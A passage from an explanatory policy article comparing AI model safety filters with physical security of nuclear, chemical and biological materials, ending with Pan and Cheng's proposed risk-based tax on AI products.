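In this example, filters are a better choice than material security if nearly all attackers use a supervised model, but they do little if most attackers avoid one. Material security works equally well whether or not attackers use a supervised model. Using both measures is always better than using either alone, but the extra benefit of filters becomes small as more attackers switch to open-weight models.

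The value of measures aimed at AI also depends on the kind of weapon. Governments know what nuclear material they need to guard and roughly how much of it there is, so extra money would probably do more good spent on securing a badly protected store than on a chatbot filter. Many chemical weapon precursors are ordinary products, but suppliers and plant inspectors can still watch the more dangerous ones. Biology has no comparable stock to guard, so preventing misuse has to rely more on better screening of DNA orders and on measures applied to the models themselves.

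Developers can also act faster than governments. A company can change a filter in days, while the US Congress left its main programme for securing dangerous chemicals without legal force for years. But a company can weaken a filter just as quickly, for example to keep up with a competitor.

The two kinds of spending rarely compete directly, since developers pay for filters and governments pay for most inspectors. Pan and Cheng propose linking them through a tax on AI products, based on how much each product could add to weapons risks. The revenue would fund extra monitoring of people who seek weapons, and companies could reduce their tax by building tools for inspectors or customs officers. The scheme would reward developers for making their models safer and would also strengthen the older controls. But it would need an agreed way to measure how much each model adds to the risk, and Pan and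 Cheng acknowledge that such risks may be impossible to quantify precisely.
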